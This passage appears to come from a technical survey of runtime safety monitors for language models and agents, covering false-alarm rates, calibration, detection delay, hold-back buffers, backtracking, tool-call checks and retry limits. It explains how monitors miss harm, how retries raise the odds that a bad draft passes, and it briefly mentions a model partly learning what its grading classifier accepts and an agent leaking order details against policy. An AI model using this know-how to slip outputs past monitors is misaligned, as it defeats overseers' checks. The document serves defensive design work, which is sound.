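| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision when 1 in 10,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 0% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 47% |

Eliminating misses would raise precision by less than one percentage point, while a tenfold cut in false alarms would raise it to nearly half. Even at 8% precision the flag is informative, because a flagged continuation is more than 800 times as likely to be bad as an average one. That may justify a brief extra check, but a system that ended every flagged conversation would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve. The later section on thresholds takes into account the harm each kind of mistake does.

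False-alarm rates depend heavily on the test material. In the SingProbe report, the larger model's monitor flagged 0.01% of answers to ordinary questions, many of them about mathematics or programming. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three separate safety classifiers on 13 datasets, most of them made up of attacks and harmful requests. The classifiers' average false-alarm rates were 6–10%, and their average miss rates were 46–59%. In the example above, a 6% false-alarm rate and a 49% miss rate would mean that only about one flag in 1,200 was correct.

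Establishing a very low rate also takes a lot of data. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n independent harmless answers, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless answers with no false alarms. Measuring the miss rate is even harder, because a random sample of that size would contain only about three bad answers. Researchers usually have to construct bad examples, which may be easier to detect than real ones.

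### Turning a score into a probability

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens. Among continuations with a score of 0.3, about 30% should turn out bad. AUROC doesn't measure this, since halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave AUROC unchanged.

To measure calibration, researchers group cases with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the observed share of bad cases. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. A common correction is temperature scaling. If a score is σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid function, temperature scaling replaces it with σ(z/T). Researchers choose T to fit a separate set of labelled cases. A T above 1 moves overconfident scores towards 0.5 without changing their order.

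This correction reduced the failure predictor's calibration error in the agent experiments from 0.245 to 0.136 on one agent and from 0.355 to 0.150 on another, but only from 0.133 to 0.129 on MiniMax-M2.1. Even after correction, the predicted probabilities were off by 13 to 15 percentage points on average. An error of that size makes little difference when half of all tasks fail, but it is far too large for harms that occur once in 10,000 continuations.

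Calibration also breaks when the share of bad cases changes. Many builders train monitors on roughly equal numbers of bad and harmless examples, whereas bad cases are rare in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends correcting for this by shifting the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). If the bad share was π₀ in training and is π₁ in use, the correction is

new log-odds = old log-odds + log[π₁ / (1 − π₁)] − log[π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

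Suppose a monitor trained on equal numbers of bad and harmless continuations gives a score of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one continuation in 10,000 is bad in actual use, the corrected probability that this one is bad is about 0.09%. This correction assumes that bad and harmless cases each still look as they did in training. New topics or a new version of the model can break that assumption. Faulkner and colleagues found that scores could still rank cases usefully on unfamiliar data after their calibration had deteriorated.

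For the medical chatbot, the designer would need to sample prefixes from real conversations at every score level, including those the monitor did not flag. Dangerous continuations are rare, so the sample could include every flagged prefix and one in a hundred of the others, each weighted a hundredfold. The designer would generate several continuations from each prefix and have pharmacists check the labels. Plotting the share of dangerous continuations against the score gives the forecast. Repeating the process with the intervention switched on gives a second curve, and the gap between the curves is the intervention's effect at each score.

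## Fitting the intervention into the time available

An accurate flag and an effective intervention still fail if they come too late. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of hazard detection for household robots, describes a robot that tried to water a plant, misjudged the distance and spilled liquid on a radio. A fast monitor detected the hazard 2.33 seconds into the episode and ordered a halt. Delays elsewhere in the system added 1.56 seconds, so the robot stopped at 3.89 seconds, after the liquid had hit the radio at 2.60 seconds. To prevent the spill, the monitor would have had to detect the hazard by 1.04 seconds.

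An intervention is in time only if

T_detect + T_decide + T_switch + T_recover < T_available.

The available time runs from the first sign a monitor could detect to the irreversible harm. Detection delay is the part before the flag, and lead time is the part after it. Three delays have to fit into the lead time. Decision time is how long it takes to choose the intervention, including any second check. Switching time is how long the system takes to stop the main model and start the intervention. Recovery time is how long the intervention then takes to remove the danger, like the braking time of a car. The robot had a lead time of 0.27 seconds and needed 1.56 seconds.

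The table applies these terms to streamed text and to an agent's tool call, a command the model issues to other software.

| Term | Streamed text | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Tokens the monitor must see before it flags, plus its running time | The same, often lasting until the command is complete |
| Decision time | A second check and the choice of intervention | A check of the command's arguments, permissions and likely effects |
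| Switching time | Stopping the display of new tokens | Cancelling the command |
| Recovery time | Deleting the unread text | None before execution; afterwards, stopping processes and restoring a snapshot |
| Irreversible effect | The user reads the text | The command changes something the system can't restore |

Some interventions add their own delays. Backtracking may need a special reset token, contrastive decoding runs a second model, and a human reviewer may take minutes. Later sections cover these delays.

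### How a hold-back buffer buys time

A hold-back buffer delays the text that the user sees. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and a check takes 0.8 seconds, the service has to withhold 50 × 0.8 = 40 tokens. The first token appears 0.8 seconds later than it would without the buffer, and the rest follow at the usual 50 tokens a second.

The stream keeps its speed only if the checks run in parallel with generation. Starting a new check at every token would mean running 40 checks at once. Running one check at a time on blocks of 40 tokens takes less compute. The model writes a block in 0.8 seconds and the check takes another 0.8, so the first text appears after 1.6 seconds. With blocks of 20 tokens, a single checker would receive a new block every 0.4 seconds and fall behind, slowing the stream to 25 tokens a second.

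In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the delay added by a monitor that checks each sentence while the model writes the next. They replayed answers averaging 160 tokens in 16 short chunks, with 36 milliseconds for each check. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds to an answer. At speeds up to 160 tokens a second, running the checks during generation added only 36 milliseconds, for the final check. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote chunks faster than the monitor could check them, so the added delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. The estimate uses the average check time, so slow checks on a busy server would add more.

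The buffer also has to make up for a late flag. If the monitor flags an error d tokens after it begins, and the model writes r tokens a second, the buffer needs

B = d + r × (T_decide + T_switch)

tokens. Suppose a monitor notices "once a day" in the methotrexate answer only at the end of the sentence, 12 tokens later. With a 0.8-second second check, the buffer has to hold 52 tokens.

Once the system stops displaying text, it can take as long to write a replacement as the patient is willing to wait.

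### How quickly monitors return a score

A probe inside the serving system adds almost no delay. *SingProbe Technical Report* reports an overhead of less than 0.5%, even with 32 requests running at once. At 50 tokens a second, that is less than 0.1 milliseconds per token. Running the probe on the prompt as well increased the time to the first token by about 1–2%.

A separate streaming classifier reads the text with its own model, so it also works when the designer has no access to the main model's hidden states. Kavumba and colleagues compare the classifier's decision time r with the main model's time per token g. If r is less than g, the decision arrives before the next token. Otherwise, about

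⌈r/g⌉ − 1

extra tokens reach the user, where the brackets mean rounding up. Their classifiers took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 9.8 milliseconds per token, so the slowest classifier barely kept up with it. A 70-billion-parameter model took 99.2 milliseconds, which left plenty of time. These are averages, and in the tightest pairing a slow decision could still let a token through.

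A judge that reads the finished answer can't act until the model has stopped writing. The service must either hide the whole answer until then or let the user read it unchecked. The next table compares the options for a service that shows only checked text, using a 1,000-token answer written at 50 tokens a second.

| Monitor | Time per check | First text visible after |
|---|---|---|
| Probe inside the serving system | Under 0.1 ms | 0.02 s |
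| Separate classifier, every token | 2.4–9.5 ms | 0.03 s |
| Separate classifier, every ten-token sentence | 36 ms | 0.24 s |
| Judge of the finished answer | 36 ms | 20 s |

Seeing the full context made little difference to the judge's accuracy in Kavumba and colleagues' tests. The best finished-answer judges averaged 83.6 out of 100 across six test sets, and the best streaming classifier averaged 81.9, measured by F1 score, which combines precision with the share of bad answers caught. A finished-answer judge is still a reasonable choice for short replies, since a 50-token answer takes only a second to write.

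### How late monitors flag

A monitor that returns scores quickly can still flag late, because it may need to see many tokens before its score crosses the threshold. Kavumba and colleagues' largest classifier flagged 2.5% of unsafe answers only after the first unsafe sentence had ended, and never flagged another 4.9%. The end of the sentence is a suitable deadline for a service that holds back each sentence until it is complete. Without this buffer, the user may already have read most of the sentence by then.

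Yu and colleagues measured which sentence of an unsafe answer triggered the first flag. Results varied greatly with the test material. On one set of answers, the average for all eight monitors was between the first and third sentences. On another, WildGuardTest, some monitors took much longer:

| Monitor | Average sentence of first flag | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 2.6 | 4.5% |
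| GPT-5.5 | 8.2 | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 13.2 | 4.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 18.2 | 6.5% |

These figures count from the start of the answer, not from the first harmful sentence, so they don't measure lead time. A monitor that reacts to a suspicious question would score well even if it flagged long before any harm appeared.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) uses a better reference point, the first harmful token, which annotators marked in 300 answers. The paper compares that token's position with the point where each monitor intervened. Its own monitor usually flagged near the marked token, while two others tended to flag earlier. The paper treats the early flags as overreactions to keywords, but they could also be correct forecasts, since these answers did become harmful. To tell the difference, a designer would have to test the monitors on safe answers with similar openings.

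The medical monitor in *SingProbe Technical Report* is meant to give advance warning. In harmful answers that contained a recognisable error, 55% of its first activations came by the time the error became recognisable. The other 45% came later, when only a buffer could have kept the error from the patient. At 50 tokens a second, the monitor's 32-token forecast covers only 0.64 seconds. A second check that takes 0.8 seconds would need a buffer of at least eight tokens, even with the earliest warning.

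Some monitors delay the flag deliberately. The one in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) can wait until it has counted k harmful tokens. A higher k reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text through before the flag. A buffer makes a higher k safer, because the user doesn't see the tokens that the monitor is still counting.

### Holding a tool call

If the system holds a command until the check returns, the check can take any length of time and still finish before the command runs. But an agent that makes 50 calls, each with a 0.8-second check, would take 40 seconds longer. The system can reduce this delay by exempting calls that cannot cause harm, or by letting the agent read other files while it waits.

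A command can become outdated while it is held for checking. For example, an agent might confirm that a backup exists and ask to delete the original, but another program might delete the backup during the check. The system should confirm such facts again just before running the command. If the check crashes or never returns, the system should not run the command, provided that doing nothing is safe.

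### When waiting causes harm

Buffers and held calls work only where a delay does no damage. In a spoken conversation, a 0.8-second buffer adds a noticeable silence before every reply. A system that writes text and then reads it aloud can check later sentences while it speaks the first, because it writes much faster than it talks, but a model that produces sound directly in real time can't check ahead this way. Yu and colleagues add that audio lacks explicit sentence boundaries, so their method would need another way to divide it.

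A car keeps moving while the system waits for a check. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 m/s had to switch to braking 54.35 m from the wall. If each check took 0.8 seconds, the car might accelerate for 1.3 seconds before the system could respond, and the switching distance would grow to about 79 m. Withholding a new steering or acceleration command wouldn't help, because the car would continue under the previous one.

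Market prices also move during a check, so a held order may go through at a worse price, and a trader who delays a sale still owns the asset if its value falls. Releasing the order unchecked is risky too, since the program usually can't reverse a completed trade.

Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, warns that calls to a language model may take too long for driving and medical robotics, and suggests using smaller models or preparing predictions in advance. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by large pretrained models, points out that the time spent diagnosing a hazard can cause the collision.

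*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a mobile robot whose monitor took 6 to 51 seconds to classify a hazard, and 20 seconds on average. At the longer delays, the warning usually came after the robot had acted. In a survey, 73% of respondents still said the monitor helped them feel safer, so users' sense of safety is poor evidence that a monitor responds in time.

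### Fast detectors and slow reasoners

Robotics researchers have developed ways to use a slow language model without stopping the robot. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) combines such a model with a fast detector on a delivery drone.

1. The detector turns a description of the scene into a vector and compares it with vectors from ordinary flights. An unusual scene raises a flag.
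2. A slower language model decides whether the scene is dangerous and, if so, which recovery plan to use, such as landing in a field.
3. In the meantime, the drone follows a path from which it can still carry out any of the plans it has offered the model.

The third step depends on two constraints. Let K be the longest time the language model may take, in control steps, and T the planning horizon. Let uᵢ(k) be the command that recovery plan i gives at step k, xᵢ the position and motion that result, and Rᵢ the safe region where the plan ends. The planner requires

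uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k) for all plans i and j while k ≤ K, and xᵢ(T + 1) ∈ Rᵢ.

All the recovery plans therefore begin with the same commands and differ only after the language model has had time to answer. In practice the drone usually slows down, which leaves it more options. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen region if a feasible plan exists at the start, the model of the drone's motion is accurate, and the language model answers within K steps.

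In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the region that the language model chose. A planner that prepared recovery plans but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that began planning only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. The drone's 100% success rate doesn't measure whether the model chose correctly. In a separate text-based test, GPT-4 ordered a recovery in 89% of hazardous situations and 10% of harmless ones. Newer models may judge better, but the planning method doesn't depend on which model it uses.

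This approach depends on the language model answering within the time limit. The simulation allowed it 1.5 seconds. On the real drone's computer, recognising objects and computing the vector took about 0.05 seconds, but answers over the internet took an average of 3.1 seconds from GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds from GPT-4. At its average simulated speed of 2.5 m/s, the drone would fly about 47 m in 18.9 seconds. Sinha and colleagues leave open what the drone should do if the answer comes too late. A designer could choose a default recovery plan in advance.

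Later work does the slow reasoning before the flag. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a model that reads images looks for possible landing places during normal flight and stores their coordinates. A language model also lists general dangers in advance, such as being near a person. After a flag, the robot compares its surroundings with this list and plans a path to a stored location, without waiting for either model.

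Comparing against the stored list was also more accurate than asking a slow model on the spot. On data from a walking robot, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe scenes, was 0.90, against 0.87 for the best slow model. That result used the best of three models for turning descriptions into vectors. The other two scored 0.66 and 0.73, so the designer has to test this choice for each robot. The image model sometimes suggested unsafe landing places, such as spots near people, and a safe place can become unsafe after the robot stores it.

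Another option is a simpler intervention when time is short. The robot safety filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) can sample many actions and choose a safe one close to the robot's original plan. If that would take too long, it executes a single action chosen by a small network that was trained beforehand for safety alone. The network takes less than half a millisecond, after the system spends about 42 milliseconds processing the camera images and instructions. On most tasks this was about as safe as sampling, although it gives less weight to finishing the task.

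*When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) proposes running a robot in real time with different amounts of computation, in still and moving scenes, to measure whether the safety gained from extra computation outweighs the harm from acting on old information. It also proposes reporting each monitor's warning lead time alongside its AUROC.

Language-model systems can use both ideas. While a slow check reviews a held command, an agent can do reversible work that will be useful whether or not the command is approved. The medical chatbot can look up the permitted dosing intervals as soon as a patient mentions methotrexate. When the answer reaches "once a", the system only has to compare the next word with a stored entry, which takes far less time than the 20 milliseconds between tokens.

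## Backtracking and resampling

If the monitor flags a problem in time, the system can delete the suspect text and try again. Resampling also increases the risk of a miss, because the monitor has to judge every new draft and could fail to catch a bad one.

### The retry loop

A system that retries after a flag goes through seven steps.

1. Choose the point to return to.
2. Restore the model's cached state at that point.
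3. Decide whether the discarded text stays in the model's context.
4. Change something, such as the random seed, the temperature or the instructions.
5. Generate a new continuation.
6. Check it.
7. Release it if it passes. Otherwise repeat, up to a fixed number of tries.

In the methotrexate answer, the monitor flags the text at "take 15 mg once a". Deleting only the last token achieves little, because the model would probably continue "once" with "a day" again. Returning to the start of the sentence lets the model phrase the dose differently, and at 50 tokens a second it can rewrite the 12 tokens in about a quarter of a second. Returning to the start of the answer also removes any earlier wording that made the mistake likely, but it discards a correct explanation of the blood tests, and rewriting 600 tokens would take 12 seconds.

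The serving software caches vectors called keys and values for every token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. A token's entries depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the software can go back by dropping all later entries. Some models instead compress the text so far into a state of fixed size, and going back requires a saved copy of the earlier state. If the monitor averages scores or counts harmful tokens, its state also needs to be restored so that the deleted text doesn't count against the new draft.

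Discarded text that stays in context may help the model avoid the same mistake or lead the model to repeat it. A compromise is to delete the failed work but keep a record of the failure. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) does this with agents that clean and analyse data. When one phase fails, the system discards that phase's output and restores the data table from the previous phase. After two such failures, it returns to planning and keeps the log of what went wrong, so the new plan can avoid the same strategy. The agents work in isolated copies, so discarded work never reaches the shared data.

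Something has to change between tries, because software that always picks the most probable token will normally produce the same text again from the same point. A higher temperature makes it pick less probable tokens more often, so drafts vary more but can also be worse. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) found that a version of Llama-3-8B they had trained gave unsafe answers to 5.2% of their test prompts when it always chose the most probable token, and to 14.4% at a temperature of 1. Changing the instructions is no more reliable. In the arithmetic experiment described earlier, telling one model to recheck its work changed none of its answers.

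### Training a model to reset itself

Zhang and colleagues trained models to discard their own unsafe answers by writing a special reset token, which they can do at any point. The software then shows the user only what follows the token, although the discarded text stays in the model's context. The same model thus contains both the monitor and the intervention, and the probability of the reset token serves as the monitor's score. The method assumes at most one reset per answer.

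The researchers trained the model in two stages. They first gave it a prompt and the opening of an unsafe answer, and trained it to continue with the reset token and a safe answer, but not to write the unsafe opening itself. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. In some pairs the better response reset after an unsafe opening, and in others the worse response reset after a safe one. Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of the safety prompts after the first stage, and on 49.9% after both.

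On a test set of 1,033 harmful prompts, the reset-trained model gave unsafe answers to 1.5%, compared with 5.2–5.3% for models trained on the same data without resets. Its general helpfulness score did not fall. However, the same safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, filtered the training examples and graded the answers, so the model may partly have learned what that classifier accepts.

On these prompts, the first useful token arrived about one second later, and the system produced 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Some of this slowdown was unnecessary, because the model sometimes deleted safe text. Making the reset token slightly less probable removed most of the delay with little loss of safety, but making it much less probable doubled the unsafe rate. This is like raising a monitor's threshold. Outside the safety tests, the models almost never reset.

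This test counts a refusal of a harmful prompt as a success, so it doesn't show whether a model can replace a wrong answer with a right one. After a refusal, the methotrexate patient would still need the correct dose. Zhang and colleagues warn that factual and reasoning errors may be harder for a model to recognise than unsafe content, and a model can't reset in response to an error it doesn't recognise.

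### Rewinding part of an answer

A full reset is wasteful when the fault is one sentence in a long answer. At 50 tokens a second, resetting at token 900 discards 18 seconds of writing. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace only the faulty passage. The model writes a backtrack token, repeats the passage word for word, then writes a replace token and a new version. Each safety policy has its own pair of tokens, so an operator can make one kind of correction rarer or turn it off. A medical researcher, for example, might turn off a rule against giving medical information.

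The researchers tested BSAFE by having models continue 100 partial answers that began helpfully but had just turned toxic. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary instruction training continued unsafely in 66% of cases, compared with 7% for the BSAFE version. Every partial answer contained toxic text, so the result doesn't show how often the BSAFE model would delete harmless text.

Repeating the faulty passage takes time. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) replaced the repetition with a single command to delete the last X tokens. The model names the type of violation, writes the command and continues, while the serving software removes those tokens from the text shown to the user. Together with new training data, this saved an average of 73 tokens per correction, or roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model. The software doesn't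 rewind the cache, so the deleted passage stays in the model's context. The hold-back buffer must be at least as long as the longest passage the model may delete, or the user will see text disappear.

The new training data also improved the quality of general conversation. BSAFE's examples came from a model that wrote both the questions and answers that turned harmful partway through. A model trained on them won only 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary instruction-tuned model on general conversation. For the 2026 method, the researchers inserted a harmful passage into each of a set of good answers, so they knew where to cut and how the answer should continue. The win rate rose to 49.4%.

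Reinforcement learning followed, with a language model as critic. The critic graded each complete answer, and the training rewarded the model as follows.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No violation and no backtracking | +1 |
| Violation deleted, replacement safe, coherent and useful | +1 |
| Violation deleted, replacement fails on any of these | −0.2 |
| Harmless text deleted | −0.5 |
| Violation left in place | −1 |

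These rewards imply a threshold for backtracking. Let q be the probability that a passage is a violation, and suppose the rest of the answer is clean. If every correction succeeds, backtracking earns q − 0.5(1 − q) on average and carrying on earns (1 − q) − q, so backtracking is better when q is above about 43%. If every correction fails, the threshold rises to about 65%. A corrected violation earns as much as a clean answer, so the rewards discourage violations only through the risk that the correction fails.

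On harmful requests from a collection of chatbot conversations, the unsafe rate fell from 24% with ordinary instruction training to 1% with backtracking training. To measure backtracking's contribution, Sel and colleagues blocked the backtracking tokens in the trained model. The unsafe rate rose to 18%, or to 7% when they blocked the tokens only in the middle of answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from deleting faults after writing them, and some of it depended on doing so partway through an answer. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. Training with a weaker critic, 82% accurate instead of about 98%, still reduced the unsafe rate to 2–4%.

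### Rewinding a tool call

Backtracking also works on an agent's commands, provided it happens before they run. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions. In one test case, a customer asks to return a camera and gives the shop's agent an order number. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer first, but an agent guarded by a second language model looked up the order immediately and disclosed its details without identifying the customer.

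In Agent-C, a developer writes the policy as a logical rule, such as one that allows an order lookup only after the customer who owns the order has been successfully identified. The system then checks each call while the model is writing it.

1. The model writes the name of the tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If a value has the wrong type, such as text where a number belongs, Agent-C deletes only that argument and has the model write it again.
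3. When the call is complete, a solver checks whether adding it to the history of actions would break a rule.
4. If it would, Agent-C deletes the whole call, including the tool's name, and samples again with a penalty against repeating the violation.
5. If the tries run out, the agent receives an error message with possible reasons and can plan a different step.

Commercial services don't return the probability of every token, so Agent-C can't go back and regenerate a single argument with their models. Instead, it rejects the whole call and sends the full prompt again, which uses more tokens but enforces the same rules.

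Kamath and colleagues tested the system on simulated retail and airline tasks, using models from 2025.

| Model | Rules followed, without and with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4%, 100% | 71.8%, 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7%, 100% | 66.1%, 70.6% |

The 100% figure covers only the rules the developer wrote down, and it assumes no other program changes the shop's records while Agent-C checks a call. Within those limits, the solver never passes a call that breaks a rule, so the tenth try is as safe as the first. A monitor that estimates harm from text or hidden states doesn't provide this guarantee.

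### Pruning branches before harm appears

A monitor that forecasts harm can also compare several continuations while they are still short. The Sing Team tested this in *SingProbe Technical Report*. It chose 16 safe openings, each of which had led to unsafe text in three to five of eight earlier continuations. The model wrote 24 different 64-token passages from each opening, which gave 384 branches. The team recorded the monitor's score at the end of each branch and had the model complete every branch eight times. It then calculated what the unsafe rate would have been without the highest-scoring branches.

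| Branches removed | Unsafe completions, removed by score | Unsafe completions, removed at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 76% | about 76% |
| 50% | 53% | about 76% |
| 90% | 22% | about 76% |

With half the branches removed, the monitor did as well as a perfect selection based on the completions' actual outcomes. The figures imply that about 99% of the completions it discarded were unsafe. With 90% of the branches removed, a perfect selection would have left almost no unsafe completions, but the monitor's selection levelled off at 22% unsafe. The monitor was far better at identifying the worst branches than at ranking the others.

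The experiment simulated pruning on openings chosen because they could go either way, so ordinary requests would give different rates. It is also unclear how evenly the surviving branches were spread across the openings. Removing 90% leaves only 38 branches, and if the team ranked all 384 together, most of the 38 could come from a few easy openings, whereas a live service has to answer every user. Pruning also takes a lot of compute, since the model writes 24 × 64 = 1,536 tokens to advance one answer by 64, although it can write the branches in parallel.

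A system can take this further and release whichever of several drafts has the lowest score, as the branch-and-pick intervention did. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the limit of this approach. As the number of drafts grows, the chance of releasing a good one approaches the share of good drafts among those with the very lowest scores. If the monitor gives some kind of error a very low score, generating more drafts only makes it more likely that one of them contains that error. The 22% plateau is consistent with this limit.

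### Why retries weaken a monitor

Suppose every draft the model writes is bad, and each has a probability α of passing the check. The monitor catches one draft with probability 1 − α. If its errors are independent, it catches all k drafts with probability (1 − α)^k. At least one bad draft therefore passes with probability

1 − (1 − α)^k.

With α = 5%, the chance that at least one bad draft passes is 40% for ten drafts and 92% for fifty. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) use this calculation in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* to show that an error rate measured on single proposals doesn't hold for a system that retries. The calculation applies even if the model isn't trying to get past the monitor. The medical monitor described earlier missed 48% of dangerous answers at a 10% false-alarm limit. At that miss rate, at least one of three bad drafts would pass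 86% of the time.

The monitor's errors may not be independent. The table shows the range for ten bad drafts and α = 5%.

| How the misses are related | Chance that at least one bad draft passes |
|---|---|
| The monitor misses all ten or none | 5% |
| Independent | 40% |
| The monitor never misses more than one of the ten | 50% |

The last row is the worst case, which Wan and colleagues give as kα, capped at 1. Drafts written from the same prompt are often similar, which moves the figure towards the first row. Changing the temperature or the instructions makes the drafts more varied and moves the figure back towards the last row. A designer who hasn't measured how the drafts are related should assume the worst case.

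Usually some of the drafts are good. Take a monitor with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and let b be the share of drafts that are bad. On each try, a bad draft passes with probability 0.1b and a good one with probability 0.95(1 − b). Let s be the sum of the two, which is the chance that anything passes. Iyengar gives an exact formula for this kind of selection, and it puts the chance of releasing a bad draft within N tries at

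(0.1b / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

The next table applies it to an easy request, where 20% of drafts are bad, and a hard one, where 95% are.

| Request | Tries allowed | Bad draft released | Good draft released | Nothing released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 2.0% | 76.0% | 22.0% |
| Easy | 3 | 2.5% | 96.4% | 1.1% |
| Easy | Unlimited | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |
| Hard | 1 | 9.5% | 4.8% | 85.8% |
| Hard | 3 | 24.6% | 12.3% | 63.1% |
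| Hard | 10 | 52.3% | 26.2% | 21.5% |
| Hard | Unlimited | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

Retrying works well on the easy request, where it turns almost all the false alarms into good answers and adds only 0.6 percentage points of bad ones. On the hard request, two out of three drafts that pass the monitor are bad. The system releases a bad answer 9.5% of the time if it abstains after one flagged draft, about 25% of the time if it allows three tries, and 67% of the time if it retries until a draft passes, which takes seven drafts on average.

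Checking each draft several times helps only if the checks make different mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote passes such answers more reliably than a single judge does. Voting increases the share of accepted answers that are wrong whenever it raises the pass rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. For example, this happens if one judge passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, while a panel of five passes 88% and 36%, because the first rate rises by a tenth and the second by a fifth. Real judges showed this effect on those mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

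### Certifying a set of actions at once

As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose that the verifier compute the full set of actions it will allow before it considers any proposal. The error rate α is now the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. If the set contains none, the model can't pick an unsafe action from it, however many proposals it makes. The risk at each decision therefore stays at or below α. The researchers also prove that a verifier can limit the risk from every possible model to α only if its whole set is free of unsafe actions with probability at least 1 − α.

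To build the certified set, the verifier lists every state of the world that fits what it has observed, works out which actions are safe in each, and keeps those that are safe in all of them. Suppose an agent is freeing space on a server and can't tell whether last night's backup finished. Temporary files are safe to delete either way, but old records are safe to delete only if the backup finished. The certified set therefore includes deleting the temporary files but not the records, and the verifier will reject deleting the records however many times the agent proposes it. If the verifier computes the set by fixed rules, this step can go wrong only if the true state is missing from its list. If the set is empty, the fallback takes over.

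Risks still add up over a task. With 50 decisions and α = 0.1% at each, the chance of a violation is at most 5%, plus the chance that the fallback's own safety argument is wrong. Wan and colleagues show that the Simplex architecture is a special case. Its decision module has exact state information and receives one proposal per step, so retries aren't a problem.

Certification can't make up for missing information. Suppose the verifier receives the same data whether or not the backup exists. A rule that allows the agent to delete the records 90% of the time when there is a backup will also allow it 90% of the time when there is none. In general, if an action is safe in only one of two indistinguishable states, the chance of wrongly allowing it and the chance of wrongly refusing it add up to at least 1. Generating more drafts or rechecking the same data doesn't change this sum. The system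 has to obtain new data, for example by querying the backup service, or choose an action that is safe either way.

The stored table of dosing intervals works as a certified set for the methotrexate answer. For rheumatoid arthritis it contains "once a week", so the check rejects "once a day" however many phrasings the chatbot tries. Nobody can list every safe paragraph of advice in advance, so for free text the designer has to limit the number of tries instead.

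### How many tries to allow

A cap on the number of tries is useful because the system doesn't know which requests are hard, and each rejection is evidence that the current one is. If the system already knew that a request was hard, the number of tries would not affect the quality of what passed, since two out of three passing drafts would be bad whether they came on the first try or the hundredth.

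Suppose 90% of requests are easy and 10% are hard, with the same monitor as before. After each rejection, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that the request is hard, and then the share of passing drafts that are bad.

| Try | Chance that the request is hard | Share of drafts passing on this try that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 30% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 63% | 18% |
| 4 | 87% | 38% |
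| 5 | 96% | 55% |

Let a good answer be worth 1, a bad answer cost h, and no answer count as 0. If a share q of the drafts that pass on the next try would be bad, releasing one is worth (1 − q) − hq on average. The system should therefore try again only while

q < 1 / (1 + h).

If a bad answer does as much harm as a good one does good, the limit is 50% and the system should allow up to four tries. If the harm is four times the good, the limit is 20% and the cap is three tries. The cap falls to two tries at nine times and one at nineteen. At thirty times, even a first draft that passes isn't worth releasing. Counting the time and computing power each try takes would lower these caps. The later section on thresholds covers what to do when the tries run out.

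Experiments with real models support low caps on resampling. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write 200 solutions per programming task. They simulated a system that submits the first solution to pass a short set of tests, and used a much longer set to find the errors the short one missed. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of tries was often below ten. It could be zero for weak models when errors were penalized heavily. Tasks that needed more attempts tended to be harder, and the solutions that finally passed were more often wrong.

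*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. When human experts rechecked solutions that had passed an automatic check, the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts a problem had needed. Language-model judges underestimated this share, so a designer who relies on them for labels will probably set the cap too high.

Differences in problem difficulty also limit how much retrying can achieve. In Iyengar's data, an older Llama model succeeded on an average of 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct solution 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. A second model struggled with many of the same problems, so switching models between tries would help less than the average success rates suggest.

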